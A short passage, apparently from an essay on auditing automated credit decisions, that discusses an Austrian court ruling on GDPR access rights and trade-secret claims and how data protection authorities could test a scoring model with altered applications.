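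The court's decision about secrecy may be the most useful part of the Austrian case for auditors. A court-appointed expert wanted the company to give the woman a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check its account. This would have been the kind of pooled data that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe. The court didn't give her a right to see other people's data. But if a company claims that information is a trade secret or contains such data, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities demand any information they need for their work. If that includes the model's outputs for a few altered applications, an authority could run the single-reversion test on a suspicious letter without the bank having to reveal its model to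 anyone else.
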